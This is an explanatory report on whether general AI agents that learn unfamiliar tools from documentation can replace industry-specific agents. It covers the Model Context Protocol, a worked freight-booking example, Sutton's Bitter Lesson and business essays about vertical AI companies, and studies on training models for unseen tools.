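# Can general AI agents that handle unfamiliar tools replace agents built for one field?

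## What are general agents, vertical agents and unseen tools?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model for the next choice. Agents answer customer emails, review contracts, write code and query databases. Many companies sell vertical agents, also known as specialised or domain-specific agents, which are built for a single industry or business function, such as law or customer service. A general agent works in many fields without anyone re-engineering it for each. Programs can reach most business software through an API (application programming interface, a set of commands that one program offers to others), so a general agent that could learn to use any API from its documentation might do the work of many vertical ones. Whether it can depends on how well it handles unseen tools, which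 are tools that were not in its training, and on how much of a vertical agent consists of tool use.

### The agent loop

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can invoke, such as a database query or an API call. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the request, the descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls, then writes either a tool call or a final answer. The model only produces text, so the code around it, called the harness, sends each call to the right server and adds the reply to the model's next input. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) counts prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic as parts of the harness. The language model itself is called the backbone model.

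Take an invented freight company whose booking system offers one tool. All the agent has to go on is the tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and parameters:

```json
{
  "name": "book_container",
  "description": "Book one container. Returns a booking reference.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string", "description": "Five-letter port code"},
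      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Five-letter port code"},
      "container": {"type": "string", "enum": ["20GP", "40GP", "40HC"]},
      "weight_kg": {"type": "number"},
      "pickup_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "container", "weight_kg", "pickup_date"]
  }
}
```

On 7 December 2026 a customer asks for one standard 40-foot container of lithium batteries, 18 tonnes, Rotterdam to Santos, collected as soon as possible. The model writes this call:

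```json
{"name": "book_container",
 "arguments": {"origin": "NLRTM", "destination": "BRSSZ",
               "container": "40GP", "weight_kg": 18000,
               "pickup_date": "2026-12-08"}}
```

The call fits the schema in every respect and the server still rejects it, with the message "pickup_date must be at least 3 days ahead. Today is 2026-12-07." The harness passes the message on. The model sends the same call with `"pickup_date": "2026-12-10"`, and back comes a booking reference. (Had the customer insisted on the 8th, the right next step would have been a question to the customer, not a new date.)

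For that booking, the schema gave the field names and types, and the error message gave the three-day rule. The port codes and the meaning of 40GP, a forty-foot general-purpose container, came from the model's training, because they are common in public text. Lithium batteries count as dangerous goods at sea and need a declaration, but neither the schema nor the server's messages included this rule, so the booking went through without a declaration. A good model may well have learned the rule in training, since it is public. But an agent can't find out that this carrier takes batteries only on certain sailings unless somebody has written that down where the agent will read it.

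Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the loop into notation. One tool call is

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

where $d$ is the tool, $u$ the arguments, $s$ the state of the outside system before the call, $f$ the feedback and $s'$ the state afterwards. At step $t$ the model can choose any pair $(d, u)$ or stop with an answer, $\text{Finish}(y)$. It draws its choice from a policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history so far, $m_t$ the agent's memory and $\theta$ the model's weights. In an ordinary deployment $\theta$ stays fixed while the agent works, so anything it learns about an unfamiliar tool on the job has to arrive as text, through the schema, other documentation or $f$. The state $s$ stays hidden apart from whatever $f$ reveals, which is why the battery booking looks like a success from the inside.

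### The Model Context Protocol

Agents need a way to find schemas and send calls, and building a custom connector for every system is a lot of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside systems; its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. Claude and ChatGPT both support it. Its maintainers count close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads only loosely measure how many people use MCP.

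Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application sends a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, description and input schema, and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. The list can vary with the caller's credentials. The protocol keeps no session, so a server that needs to track a half-finished order, for example, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls.

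The specification also separates two kinds of error. Unknown tools and malformed requests produce protocol errors, which a model can seldom fix. Bad dates, failed APIs and broken business rules produce tool execution errors, which applications should show to the model so that it can try again. Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, an accepted change to the standard, clarified this distinction. Its example is a flight-booking tool with a problem much like the freight tool's, because a schema can fix the format of a date but cannot require the date to be in the future. When the error didn't reach the model, the coding tool Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and then repeat the identical call three times.

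Schemas have since become more expressive. The July 2026 version allows conditional rules, such as a lower weight limit for a smaller container. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that these rules were often in free-text descriptions or in the server's own checks before. A rule that depends on today's date still has to be put outside the schema. MCP only standardizes how calls are sent, so connecting an agent to the freight company through it doesn't give the agent any more knowledge of batteries.

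### What a vertical agent consists of

There is no agreed line between general and vertical agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) counts an agent as domain-specific if it has a fixed range of tasks and can use only the tools they require. *Agentic Systems* (2025) places the specialisation in the model, which developers fine-tune (train further) on the field's knowledge and workflows. According to McGrath and Downie's IBM explainer, *What are vertical AI agents?*, developers build most vertical agents on general-purpose models, then adapt them by fine-tuning or by adding relevant documents to the model's input.

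It helps to take the product apart. A vertical agent for freight would have roughly these layers:

- a backbone model, which reads requests and writes calls;
- a harness, perhaps with a scripted check that halts any booking above a set value;
- tools, meaning connections to the booking system, sailing schedules and customs forms;
- domain knowledge, such as dangerous-goods rules and carrier contracts, which may sit in the model's weights, in its prompts or in documents it can look up;
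- the product around all this: accounts, permissions, audit logs, data-protection terms, a support line, and a company to hold responsible when a container ends up in the wrong port.

The backbone model is often the least distinctive of these. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, runs its platform on models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026). Any competitor can rent the same models. As Grupen describes it, Harvey's own contribution is mostly selection and control: it tests which model suits which legal task, reroutes requests when a provider fails, processes data in the customer's region, and lets a firm's administrators switch a provider off.

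Some vendors do train their own models, but they rarely start from scratch. Harvey later built a legal model, Tenet, by further training Kimi K3, a general model with downloadable weights. The customer-service agent Fin runs on Apex, which its makers trained on millions of support conversations. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the company said Apex also began as another developer's open-weight model, but declined to name it. So "a specialised model" usually means a general model with extra training.

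The harness can affect an agent's score quite a lot even when the model stays the same. On the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, the base Kimi K3 has a published score of 58.8%, and it reached 67.5% in Harvey's own harness. With the same change, Anthropic's Fable 5 gained 7.7%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2%. If a general agent and a legal agent differ in both model and harness, comparing them therefore can't show which of the two caused the difference in scores.

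*The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further and argues that a vertical agent's advantage comes from combining domain data, evaluation and tool execution in one workflow, where the vendor gradually collects records of what fails and why, and never came from the base model. This is an argument about business strategy, not a measurement. It also leaves open whether those records would be just as useful to a general agent if it were given them.

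An agent is general if its builders don't modify it for each new setting. Rodionov calls an agent "environment-agnostic" when its code, prompts and starting tools stay the same everywhere, and adds that the term doesn't guarantee success. The agent receives a description of each new setting, possibly with files, and may write its own helper programs. By that standard, an agent is still general if a freight company connects its tools and supplies a manual, but not if a developer writes freight-specific control code. Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them, are a borderline case.

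### Four degrees of "unseen"

An unseen tool is one that did not appear in the model's tool-use training. The term covers very different situations, and a model might handle some and fail at others. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that changes one thing at a time, and its categories are a good starting point for distinguishing these situations.

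The mildest change is a new name, with the tool's description and behaviour left the same. `book_container` becomes `reserve_box` or, in the extreme version that Lv and colleagues tried, a random label such as `Tool_2A3D`. An agent that reads the description still has the information it needs, but one that has only learned to associate certain names with certain requests won't know which tool to use.

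A changed schema presents the same operations in a different arrangement. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A revised version merges the original 13 tools, such as Go, Take and Heat, into 5 broader ones, each with a parameter that selects the action. The household is unchanged, but a call in the old form returns only "Invalid tool format". *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' performance differs greatly between schemas for the same functions, and notes that benchmarks normally test just one.

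A tool may also do something that no training tool did. For a model that has only booked things, a tool that contests a port's late-collection charges would qualify. The usual formal definition of unseen tools is too loose to capture this difference. *Toolcompass* (2026) requires that the training tools and the unseen tools have no member in common, $\mathcal{U}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{U}_{\text{unseen}} = \emptyset$, but allows them to share functions, so a second airline's booking API would count as unseen even though it does hardly anything new. A worse case is a tool that keeps its old name but behaves differently. Lv and colleagues took a tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 in training and redefined it to multiply by 0.1, so a model that relies on what it learned in training gets a wrong answer and no error message.

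The largest step is to a new domain with its own rules. Lv and colleagues moved their agent from address queries to medical registration, which changed the requests, tools and results together, but they deliberately kept the same sequence of search, select and confirm. That sequence does not stay the same across real industries, and a freight agent has to deal with rules that have no counterpart in address lookup, so their test is probably easier than a move between real industries.

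These degrees have no sharp boundaries between them. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) grades each test tool's novelty on a scale, based on how closely its documentation resembles that of the training tools. This is practical, but similar wording doesn't always mean similar function.

### Why public benchmarks may not be unseen

Research on tool use often uses two public tests. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks whether models write correct calls, and τ-bench, with its successor τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and, in the newer version, a telecoms company. Researchers now also train models on material from both. *SEAL* (2026) splits the multi-turn part of BFCL into 400 scenarios for training and 400 for evaluation, so no scenario appears in both sets, but tools can. *Trajectory2Gym*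 (2026) builds training interactions from the same 50 airline tasks it later uses for testing, though with new dialogues, and calls this a "seen-task" setting. For BFCL, it keeps the training and test examples separate but acknowledges that related tool behaviours may occur in both.

Training and test data can overlap even when they share no files. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains on web APIs from 49 categories, including e-commerce, and then tests on benchmarks that include τ²-bench's online shop. The model could have had a lot of practice at looking up orders even if none of the tools are identical. Overlap is even harder to judge for commercial models, because their developers do not publish the training data. A model may also have read a public API's manual as ordinary web text, even if nobody trained it to call that API.

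*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) found that models that had scored near the maximum on τ²-bench did worse on newly generated tasks in the same setting. This hints that familiarity may have raised their earlier scores, but the method is designed to generate difficult tasks, so the drop could just as easily reflect difficulty. The cleanest test would use long-tail tools, which only a few organisations (often just one) use and which training data therefore seldom contains. A general agent would also encounter such tools when first deployed inside a company.

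### What "unnecessary" could mean

The claim that general agents will make vertical agents unnecessary could mean that nobody needs a separate model for law or freight, that nobody needs a separate harness, or that nobody needs to buy a separate product. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

Harvey's customers were already using general models in March 2026, so a legal agent without a legal model was an ordinary commercial product. Harvey later trained a legal model, but neither development made its software redundant.

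Rodionov's experiments show that a general agent can have all the relevant information and still do worse than a specialized one. His agent, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. It scored below an agent whose harness, or control code, was written for those games. The general agent already had instructions on when to reset a game, but moving that decision into a script recovered roughly 34 to 60% of the gap. The experiments tested one agent design on puzzle games, so the size of the effect may differ in office work, but it isn't obvious that better reading of the documentation alone would have closed the gap.

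A vertical agent's product also includes terms for handling data, which don't depend on the agent's skill with unfamiliar tools. Law firms want promises that a model provider will not retain their documents or train on them, and Harvey demands both from its suppliers. If the seller of a general agent offered the same terms, the separate product might disappear for commercial reasons, even if its specialised harness survived inside the general agent. A firm could also drop the vendor's product and keep its own specialised model, and one of the two goals of Harvey's research is to let law firms build such models.

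## Why might one general agent replace many specialised ones?

The argument for replacement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Specialised agents exist largely to connect a general model to particular tools and to take it through particular workflows.
2. A model that can read documentation can make those connections, and work out the steps, by itself.
3. General models improve with each release, while a hand-built workflow stays as it is until someone rebuilds it.
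4. So the specialist's advantage shrinks with each release.

In 2023, a vendor might have sold the freight company a pipeline that picked the ports out of a customer's email, looked up their codes in a table, added three days to today's date and filled in the booking form. Each step compensated for something models did badly at the time. The general agent that booked the lithium batteries did all of this from a schema and one error message, so the company would have little reason to keep paying for the pipeline. But the agent also booked the batteries without a dangerous-goods declaration, so a vendor that knew to check for one could still sell the company a useful product.

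Premises 1 and 2 are both empirical. Premise 1, about what vendors provide, is only partly true, since much of what Harvey offers law firms is data-handling terms, model testing and administrators' controls. Researchers can test premise 2 directly by giving models tools they haven't seen. The first half of premise 3 has held up so far. In *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson*, a January 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter thought that progress had already begun to plateau, but it hadn't. The second half of premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but an old workflow's results may still improve because a vendor can put a new model inside it.

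This conclusion is an inference, and it depends on how one measures the specialist's advantage. As a made-up example, suppose a general agent completes 60% of bookings and a specialist 80%, and a year later they complete 90% and 95%. The specialist's advantage falls from 20 prevented failures per hundred bookings to 5, so it is worth about a quarter as much. But if the company hands over a thousand bookings instead of a hundred because the agents have improved, the specialist now prevents 50 failures. Even if the advantage shrinks, it leads to replacement only once it is worth less than the specialist's extra price.

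### Sutton's essay

The argument's third premise comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

His cases come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success at Go. In a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later reduced the use of such knowledge in speech recognition even further.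 Vision researchers once looked for edges and other features they had chosen themselves, but they now use neural networks that assume little beyond convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. With fixed computation, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve performance. He grants that this always helps in the short term, but says the gains eventually plateau and the added knowledge even holds back progress, because it complicates the method and makes it harder to scale. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning, the two techniques he thinks can use almost any amount of computation. He says adding human knowledge and relying on more computation needn't conflict in principle, but time researchers spend on one is time they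 can't spend on the other.

The essay's second lesson is closer to premise 2. Sutton argues that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should build in methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the machine. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." An agent that reads the error message and changes the date has made a small discovery itself, while a pipeline with the three-day rule written into it relies on one that people made.

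But Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, also relied on expert chess knowledge, some of it drawn from games that its predecessors had lost. He calls it a hybrid. Clearer support for Sutton came more than two decades later with AlphaZero and MuZero, which taught themselves to play without hand-engineered features. So in chess the hybrid approach won first and stayed ahead for a long time. Researchers may find its eventual replacement a bitter lesson, but most companies would be very happy with a product that lasted twenty years.

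It's also unclear whether Sutton would see language models as support for his view. Peike Li quotes him as saying on a September 2025 podcast that such a model is "not learning from experience", only from training data. Li bets that by about 2032 people will see pre-training on text as a cautionary tale, like hand-coded grammars. Sutton's complaint applies less to models that developers train further with RL, since those learn from the results of their own actions. It also doesn't favour vertical agents, because they run on the same language models.

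### Petersson's essays on AI companies

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, extended the argument from research to business in a series of essays in January 2025. *The Bitter Lesson Scale Beats Cleverness* quotes him as writing that models that use domain knowledge "consistently get overtaken by those that leverage compute". He saw "striking parallels" in AI products, where he thought founders were repeating the researchers' mistake.

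BestHub's *Why Vertical AI Startups Are Facing an Inevitable Downfall*, an unsigned summary that appears to cover the whole series, sorts products by how many fields they serve and by what decides the next step:

| | A fixed sequence decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| One field | A pipeline that queries a database, summarises the results with a small model, refines them with a larger one, validates them and makes slides | The same tools, with the model choosing when to use each |
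| Many fields | ChatGPT, which could do part of that job but lacked the field's constraints | Claude's computer-use feature, which operates ordinary desktop software |

Products in the top left are quick to launch because engineering makes up for what the model can't yet do. That engineering is valuable early on but becomes less so as stronger models appear. The vendor of a vertical agent, in the top right, already lets the model choose the steps, so the argument applies less directly, but the vendor still has to justify restricting the agent to one field.

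Raykar (2025) gives examples of this short-lived engineering: prompt files full of capital letters, pleading, threats and step-by-step logic about how the model should think. He says some of it was necessary with weaker models, but it may work against what current models have learned. He recommends that engineers set up an environment that gives the agent feedback. *Bitter lesson meets reality*, a reply to the claim that coding agents are already general agents, agrees with this direction. But it reports, from experience building production agents that query databases, that hand-crafting moves elsewhere rather than going away.

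To judge whether vertical companies can defend themselves, Petersson uses *7 Powers*, a book by the strategist Hamilton Helmer that lists seven sources of lasting advantage: scale economies, network economies, counter-positioning (a business model that incumbents can't copy without hurting themselves), switching costs, branding, a cornered resource, and process power (ways of working that rivals can't easily reproduce). According to BestHub, vertical AI companies rarely have scale economies, network economies, a strong brand or high switching costs. Moving to a general agent would cost almost nothing, since it amounts to hiring a remote colleague through an API.

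This last claim looks too strong. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter estimates that a bot for collecting a company's internal knowledge takes about two weeks to build, but that getting a drug company to open its chats, email and documents to it is "dauntingly difficult". Another expects companies to wait for AI features from suppliers they have already approved. That would hurt a vertical startup, but it would also slow down any general agent from a supplier the company doesn't know.

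Petersson makes one exception, for a company with a resource that is both exclusive to it and required for the job, such as unique data, patents or infrastructure. The dangerous-goods rules that freight agents need don't qualify, because anyone can read them. Ten years of chat logs that only one vendor has may not qualify either, because a good model may work well without them.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, says that much proprietary data records human effort, such as phone calls and surveys, that AI can now repeat. This is a reason to expect that such data will seldom protect a specialised vendor. He makes an exception for data that customers entrust to a company to use on their behalf, such as their financial portfolios. But customers can usually entrust the same data to another company,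 so it protects a vendor only as long as they trust that vendor more. Access to a tool may give more lasting protection. If the owner of a booking system refuses to let outside agents call it, those agents can't use it, however well they read documentation.

The series also forecast that between 2025 and 2027, general agents would become reliable enough to replace many workflow-based products and reduce low-skill hiring. BestHub lists five things that might delay this: stalled scaling, regulation after a major incident, distrust of agents that hallucinate and act on their own, labs that keep their best models to themselves, and high running costs. Scaling hasn't stalled, and the forecast has about a year left. The forecast is narrower than the essays' rhetoric, since a vendor that replaced its own pipeline with a vertical agent would help fulfil it.

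### The long tail of tools

General agents may also have an advantage with rarely used tools. Few vendors will write a connector for a booking system that only one freight company uses, so an agent that can learn the system from its documentation has hardly any specialised competitors.

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, came close to this argument on a panel at a Beijing summit in January 2026, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). He cited a co-founder of the agent company Manus as saying that the most interesting part of building general agents is solving long-tail problems. He meant problems that people can't get solved elsewhere, a broader category than problems involving rare tools. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who helped create τ-bench, was on the same panel but didn't make the argument, and his remarks mostly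 support the opposite view.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, favours general agents, but on other grounds. In an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, he compares coding to the fingertips of a hand. He says coding agents improved first because tests can check code, and that the aim is an agent that is good at coding among other things. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), his talk at the Beijing summit was about training efficiency and long context, though he mentioned that the K2 model could make two to three hundred tool calls in a row.

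Where no vendor sells a specialised agent, a general agent takes over from a clerk or a custom script, so success with tools that few people use wouldn't by itself make any specialised agent unnecessary. The threat to vendors is indirect, because a law firm that already has a general agent for its own unusual internal systems may wonder why it needs another agent for contracts.

### Does a lesson about research apply to products?

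Sutton was addressing AI researchers and never mentions products. Several people in the Hacker News discussion object to Petersson's first essay for this reason. One says that Sutton's point makes sense for developing new AI but barely applies to using it in products. Another says that application builders, unlike researchers, have to get a reliable system out of a capable but unreliable model. A third asks whether anyone should have refused to build a good spam filter 25 years ago because some later technology would do the job.

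The spam-filter question is the hardest to answer, because Sutton himself says that human knowledge helps in the short term. A business can earn back its costs in that time and then build something else. So even if the analogy holds completely, it implies that today's workflows won't last, which is little help to a founder deciding whether to build one.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) raises a deeper objection. Search and learning need a score to improve against, and Sutton's fields had objectives that were easy to measure. A game of Go has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against the speech. People in companies disagree about what good work is, and even when they agree, they may not record the interactions that produced it. A booking server's response only measures whether it accepted the call, so the booking with undeclared batteries counted as a success.

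*The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can by Ethan Mollick* discusses an essay by Mollick, who studies AI and organisations. He cites a theory that organisations are chaotic "garbage cans" of problems and solutions. The question is then whether to design agents carefully around a company's processes or to train general ones to reach good outcomes however they can. If outcome training works, nobody has to map those processes first. Lin is optimistic about this, at least on the technical side. He told the panel that clients' "pure junk" data used to make fine-tuning painful, but that with RL, developers can often fix a weakness with a set of queries and a little training, even without perfect labels.

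Sutton's pattern should therefore carry over best to work whose outcomes are easy to check. A company can find out fairly easily whether a customer's problem went away, but it may not learn whether a contract clause was wise until the clause is tested in a lawsuit, perhaps ten years later.

### What a model can't know

CharlieDigital writes in the Hacker News discussion that however good AI becomes, it "can't answer about what it doesn't know". His example is a drug in a pharmaceutical company's pipeline, with its details scattered across internal systems. Another commenter adds that much of what people use to make decisions is undocumented intuition from years in one job.

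These are two separate problems. The drug's details are written down, and an agent with the right permissions could look them up. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026) argues that breadth is now a commodity and domain knowledge is the competitive advantage. Its examples from invoice processing include vendor codes, the chart of accounts, the late-fee policy, and the way a particular contract splits costs across properties. Most of these are records in some system. Even if nobody has written down how costs are usually split, past invoices coded by staff show it, and the essay counts such data as a way for experts to pass on what they know. A general agent with access to those invoices could presumably learn from them too.

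Intuition that has left no trace in any records is harder for a general agent to learn, but a specialist's model lacks it too, so somebody has to ask the people who have it. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist on the Beijing panel, pointed to the software company Palantir, which sends engineers to work inside its customers' organisations to bridge the gap between general AI and real work. This is a strong argument for paying someone to gather knowledge, and a vendor that has done it at fifty freight companies will know what to ask at the next one. But it doesn't justify a separate model, because once someone has written the answers down, for instance as a skill, either kind of agent can read them.

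### Specialists can adopt new models too

A vendor can rent new models rather than compete with them, as Harvey does for its legal agent. If each release improves the general agent, it should improve the legal agent too.

Petersson answers that specialists who do this lose what distinguishes them. Their workflows were valuable because they compensated for the model's weaknesses. When a stronger model arrives, the vendor can keep the workflow, which now adds little and may get in the way, or remove it and sell a product much like a general agent.

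Harvey's harness offers some evidence that a workflow can get in a model's way. On one benchmark of corporate-law tasks, it lowered one model's score but raised the scores of two others. Finding out which models the harness helps is part of what Harvey sells.

The answer also fails for anything that wasn't built to compensate for a weak model. An audit log doesn't become less useful when the model gets smarter, and a rule that a person must approve large bookings may matter more as agents handle more of them. Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* makes a similar point about coding products. Cursor is built around the code editor, Claude Code around the terminal and Replit around a cloud workspace, and each reflects a view of how developers should work. Yao told the Beijing panel that even as coding models grow more powerful, the tools and context around them are what "unlock real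 productivity". From his own experience, he thought better deployment could multiply returns 10 or even 100 times without a smarter model, though he gave no measurements.

Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, took a position between Yao's and Petersson's. He said the foundation model will absorb any problem that a quick API tweak can solve, so an application has to go deeper first, and a lead of even six months can be enough to survive. On this view, Petersson is right about each piece of engineering but may be wrong about the company, which can move on to the next piece. The company's survival then depends on whether it moves faster than the model companies. Lin thought the model companies would usually win, because when they hit a wall they can "burn GPUs" and train a better model. But vendors can train models too, as Harvey and Fin's maker have done.

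a16z's *the incumbents are coming* suggests that a vendor could teach its model the standards of a profession and the habits of a particular customer, such as its templates, risk thresholds and escalation rules, in ways a lab couldn't. a16z is an investment firm with an interest in the success of startups that sell specialised agents. The advantage in professional standards doesn't look very secure, because OpenAI can also have experts write assignments and realistic examples. A customer's habits are harder for a lab to get, but a16z concedes that they may improve the product only for that customer, so the vendor has to learn new habits for each one. If the habits are written down, the customer can also take them to another supplier.

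OpenAI plans both a general assistant and specialised systems, so its plans don't settle which layer will stay specialised. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the Codex team wants one general assistant that people reach through their code editor, terminal or Slack and that calls on specialised tools when needed. Wu and Casado (2025), in *how openai builds for 800 million weekly users*, describe the company moving from a single general-purpose model to a portfolio of specialised systems, with fine-tuning on customers' own data. The two plans are compatible, since a law firm could use one assistant from one supplier that includes a legal model and a legal interface.

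## How does a model learn to use a tool it has never seen?

The case for general agents depends on whether a model can learn to use an unfamiliar tool from its documentation. Developers can put the documentation in the model's input without changing the model, or they can train the model beforehand to make better use of any documentation it is given. Most published experiments are about training, and most of those used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are small compared with those in commercial agents, so the gains may not carry over.

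### Reading documentation in context

The freight agent used the simplest method, in which the harness puts each tool's schema in the model's input, sometimes with a few worked examples.

Space is one limit because a model can take in only so much text at once and full schemas are long. The training tasks for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection, offered an average of 61.9 tools each. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of presenting them. In the first, the model gets every full schema at the start. In the second, it gets only three tools: one that lists all the available tools with a line for each, one that returns a tool's full description on request, and one that calls the tool. Reflection used each method about half the time during training. The second method saves space, but the model has to judge from a single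 line whether to look up a tool, which is hard if the line is carelessly written.

Another limit is that a model learns from a schema how to call a tool much better than when to call it. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReasoner*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on several visual tools but withheld A\*, a tool that finds the shortest route around obstacles, until testing. With A\* available, the model's score on navigation problems rose from 44.83 to 62.33, and 94.5% of its calls to A\* ran successfully, so it could use the correct syntax. But the model also called A\* on verification problems, where it was no help, and its score fell from 94.20 to 80.00. When the model could practise with A\* during training, it learned not to call the tool when it didn't need it, and scored 96.33 on navigation and 99.20 on verification.

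### Fine-tuning on many tools

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model imitates example transcripts. The obvious danger is that the model memorises which tool goes with which request. He, Neville and colleagues (2025), in *GenTool*, found a striking case of what narrow training can do. Mistral 7B chose the right tool 45.33% of the time without extra training, and only 18.28% of the time after fine-tuning on examples from an existing dataset. (The same training helped Llama 3.1 8B a little, so this doesn't always happen.)

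Their remedy was to train on sets of examples in which the request stays the same and the available tools change. Suppose a user asks for the coordinates of the Sydney Opera House. If no suitable tool is listed, the model should answer by itself. If a search engine is added, the model should call it, and if a dedicated location finder is also added, the model should switch to that. The paper calls these two changes "zero-to-one" and "weak-to-strong". The model can't succeed by memorising the request, because the right response depends on which tools are listed. The model also has to rank the available tools before it writes the call. Without the ranking step, accuracy fell by 6.47 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.89 for Mistral.

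GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 834 extra tools and the matching requests, which gave 33,286 training examples. After GenTool training on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 90.15% of the time, compared with 75.87% for GPT-4o without this training. But this total combines easy and hard cases. GenTool beat its strongest rival, a model trained on only one example from each pair, by 18.4 points when the request had appeared in training but the tool had not, and by 2.8 points when both were new. A company that connects its own booking system will usually bring new requests as well as a new tool, so the 2.8-point gain is more relevant to it. The experiment covered only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and requests that needed a single tool.

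Real APIs are awkward to train on because they need access keys, limit how often anyone can call them and change without warning. AI companies therefore generate synthetic tools. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading labs already train on them and cites Moonshot AI's pipeline for its Kimi models as an example. Moonshot hasn't released the dataset, so outsiders can't measure how much it contributes to Kimi's skill with tools.

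SynthTools is an open framework for the same job. A language model starts with a broad field and narrows it in steps until it reaches a tool. In one example, it goes from financial trading to options strategies, then to the task of calculating implied volatility, and finally to a Black–Scholes calculator with seven parameters and its own error messages. The example is a little odd because the calculator takes volatility as an input and returns a price, whereas implied volatility is the unknown that a trader works out from a known price. An agent would have to call the tool repeatedly with different guesses, which may be good practice, whether or not it was intended.

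A language model, rather than code, simulates each of these tools. It checks the arguments, then invents a reply that fits the current state of the task, such as whether a flight has seats left. Another model audits the replies. Castellani and colleagues produced about 6,000 tools in 100 fields this way, and found that the simulated replies were right 94% of the time. If errors were independent, a run of 20 calls would be free of them only about 29% of the time ($0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$), though the audit can catch bad replies and request new ones. The framework is a source of training material, but they don't report how much a model improves by training on it.

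Of the very large models discussed here, only Beam has a detailed public account of its tool training. Reflection trained it on tasks with 1,107 different tools, mostly from business settings such as finance, law and customer records. Reflection removed tasks that a model could pass by guessing the answer from the request or by doing nothing. More than half of the tasks involved a simulated user who revealed details only when asked, and those conversations averaged about 30 tool calls. Beam's benchmark scores can't show how much the tool data helped with unseen tools, because they are for the finished model, which also trained on code, mathematics and web search.

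### Practice in generated environments

A transcript shows one way of doing a task. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and gets a reward for good results, so it also finds out what happens when a call goes wrong. Several of the experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

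$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes the steps in attempts with positive scores more likely and the steps in attempts with negative scores less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be hard, but the model must sometimes succeed at them.

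RL also needs environments for the model to act in. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 of them, with 19,822 tools. For each theme, one agent searched the web for real data and stored it in a database. A coding agent then wrote tools to read and change the database, along with tests for them. A tool had to pass only a little over half its tests to be kept, so some presumably have bugs. The system often created a task by running a chain of tools, each using the previous one's output, and then having a language model write a request that the result would answer. It kept the task if another agent reached a consistent answer in at least two of five tries.

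Dong and colleagues held out whole benchmarks, not particular tools. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978. The biggest jumps came between 10 and 500 environments, and returns diminished after that. Some of the 20-point gain comes from training itself rather than from the variety of environments, because the starting figure is the average score of Qwen3-8B before any training.

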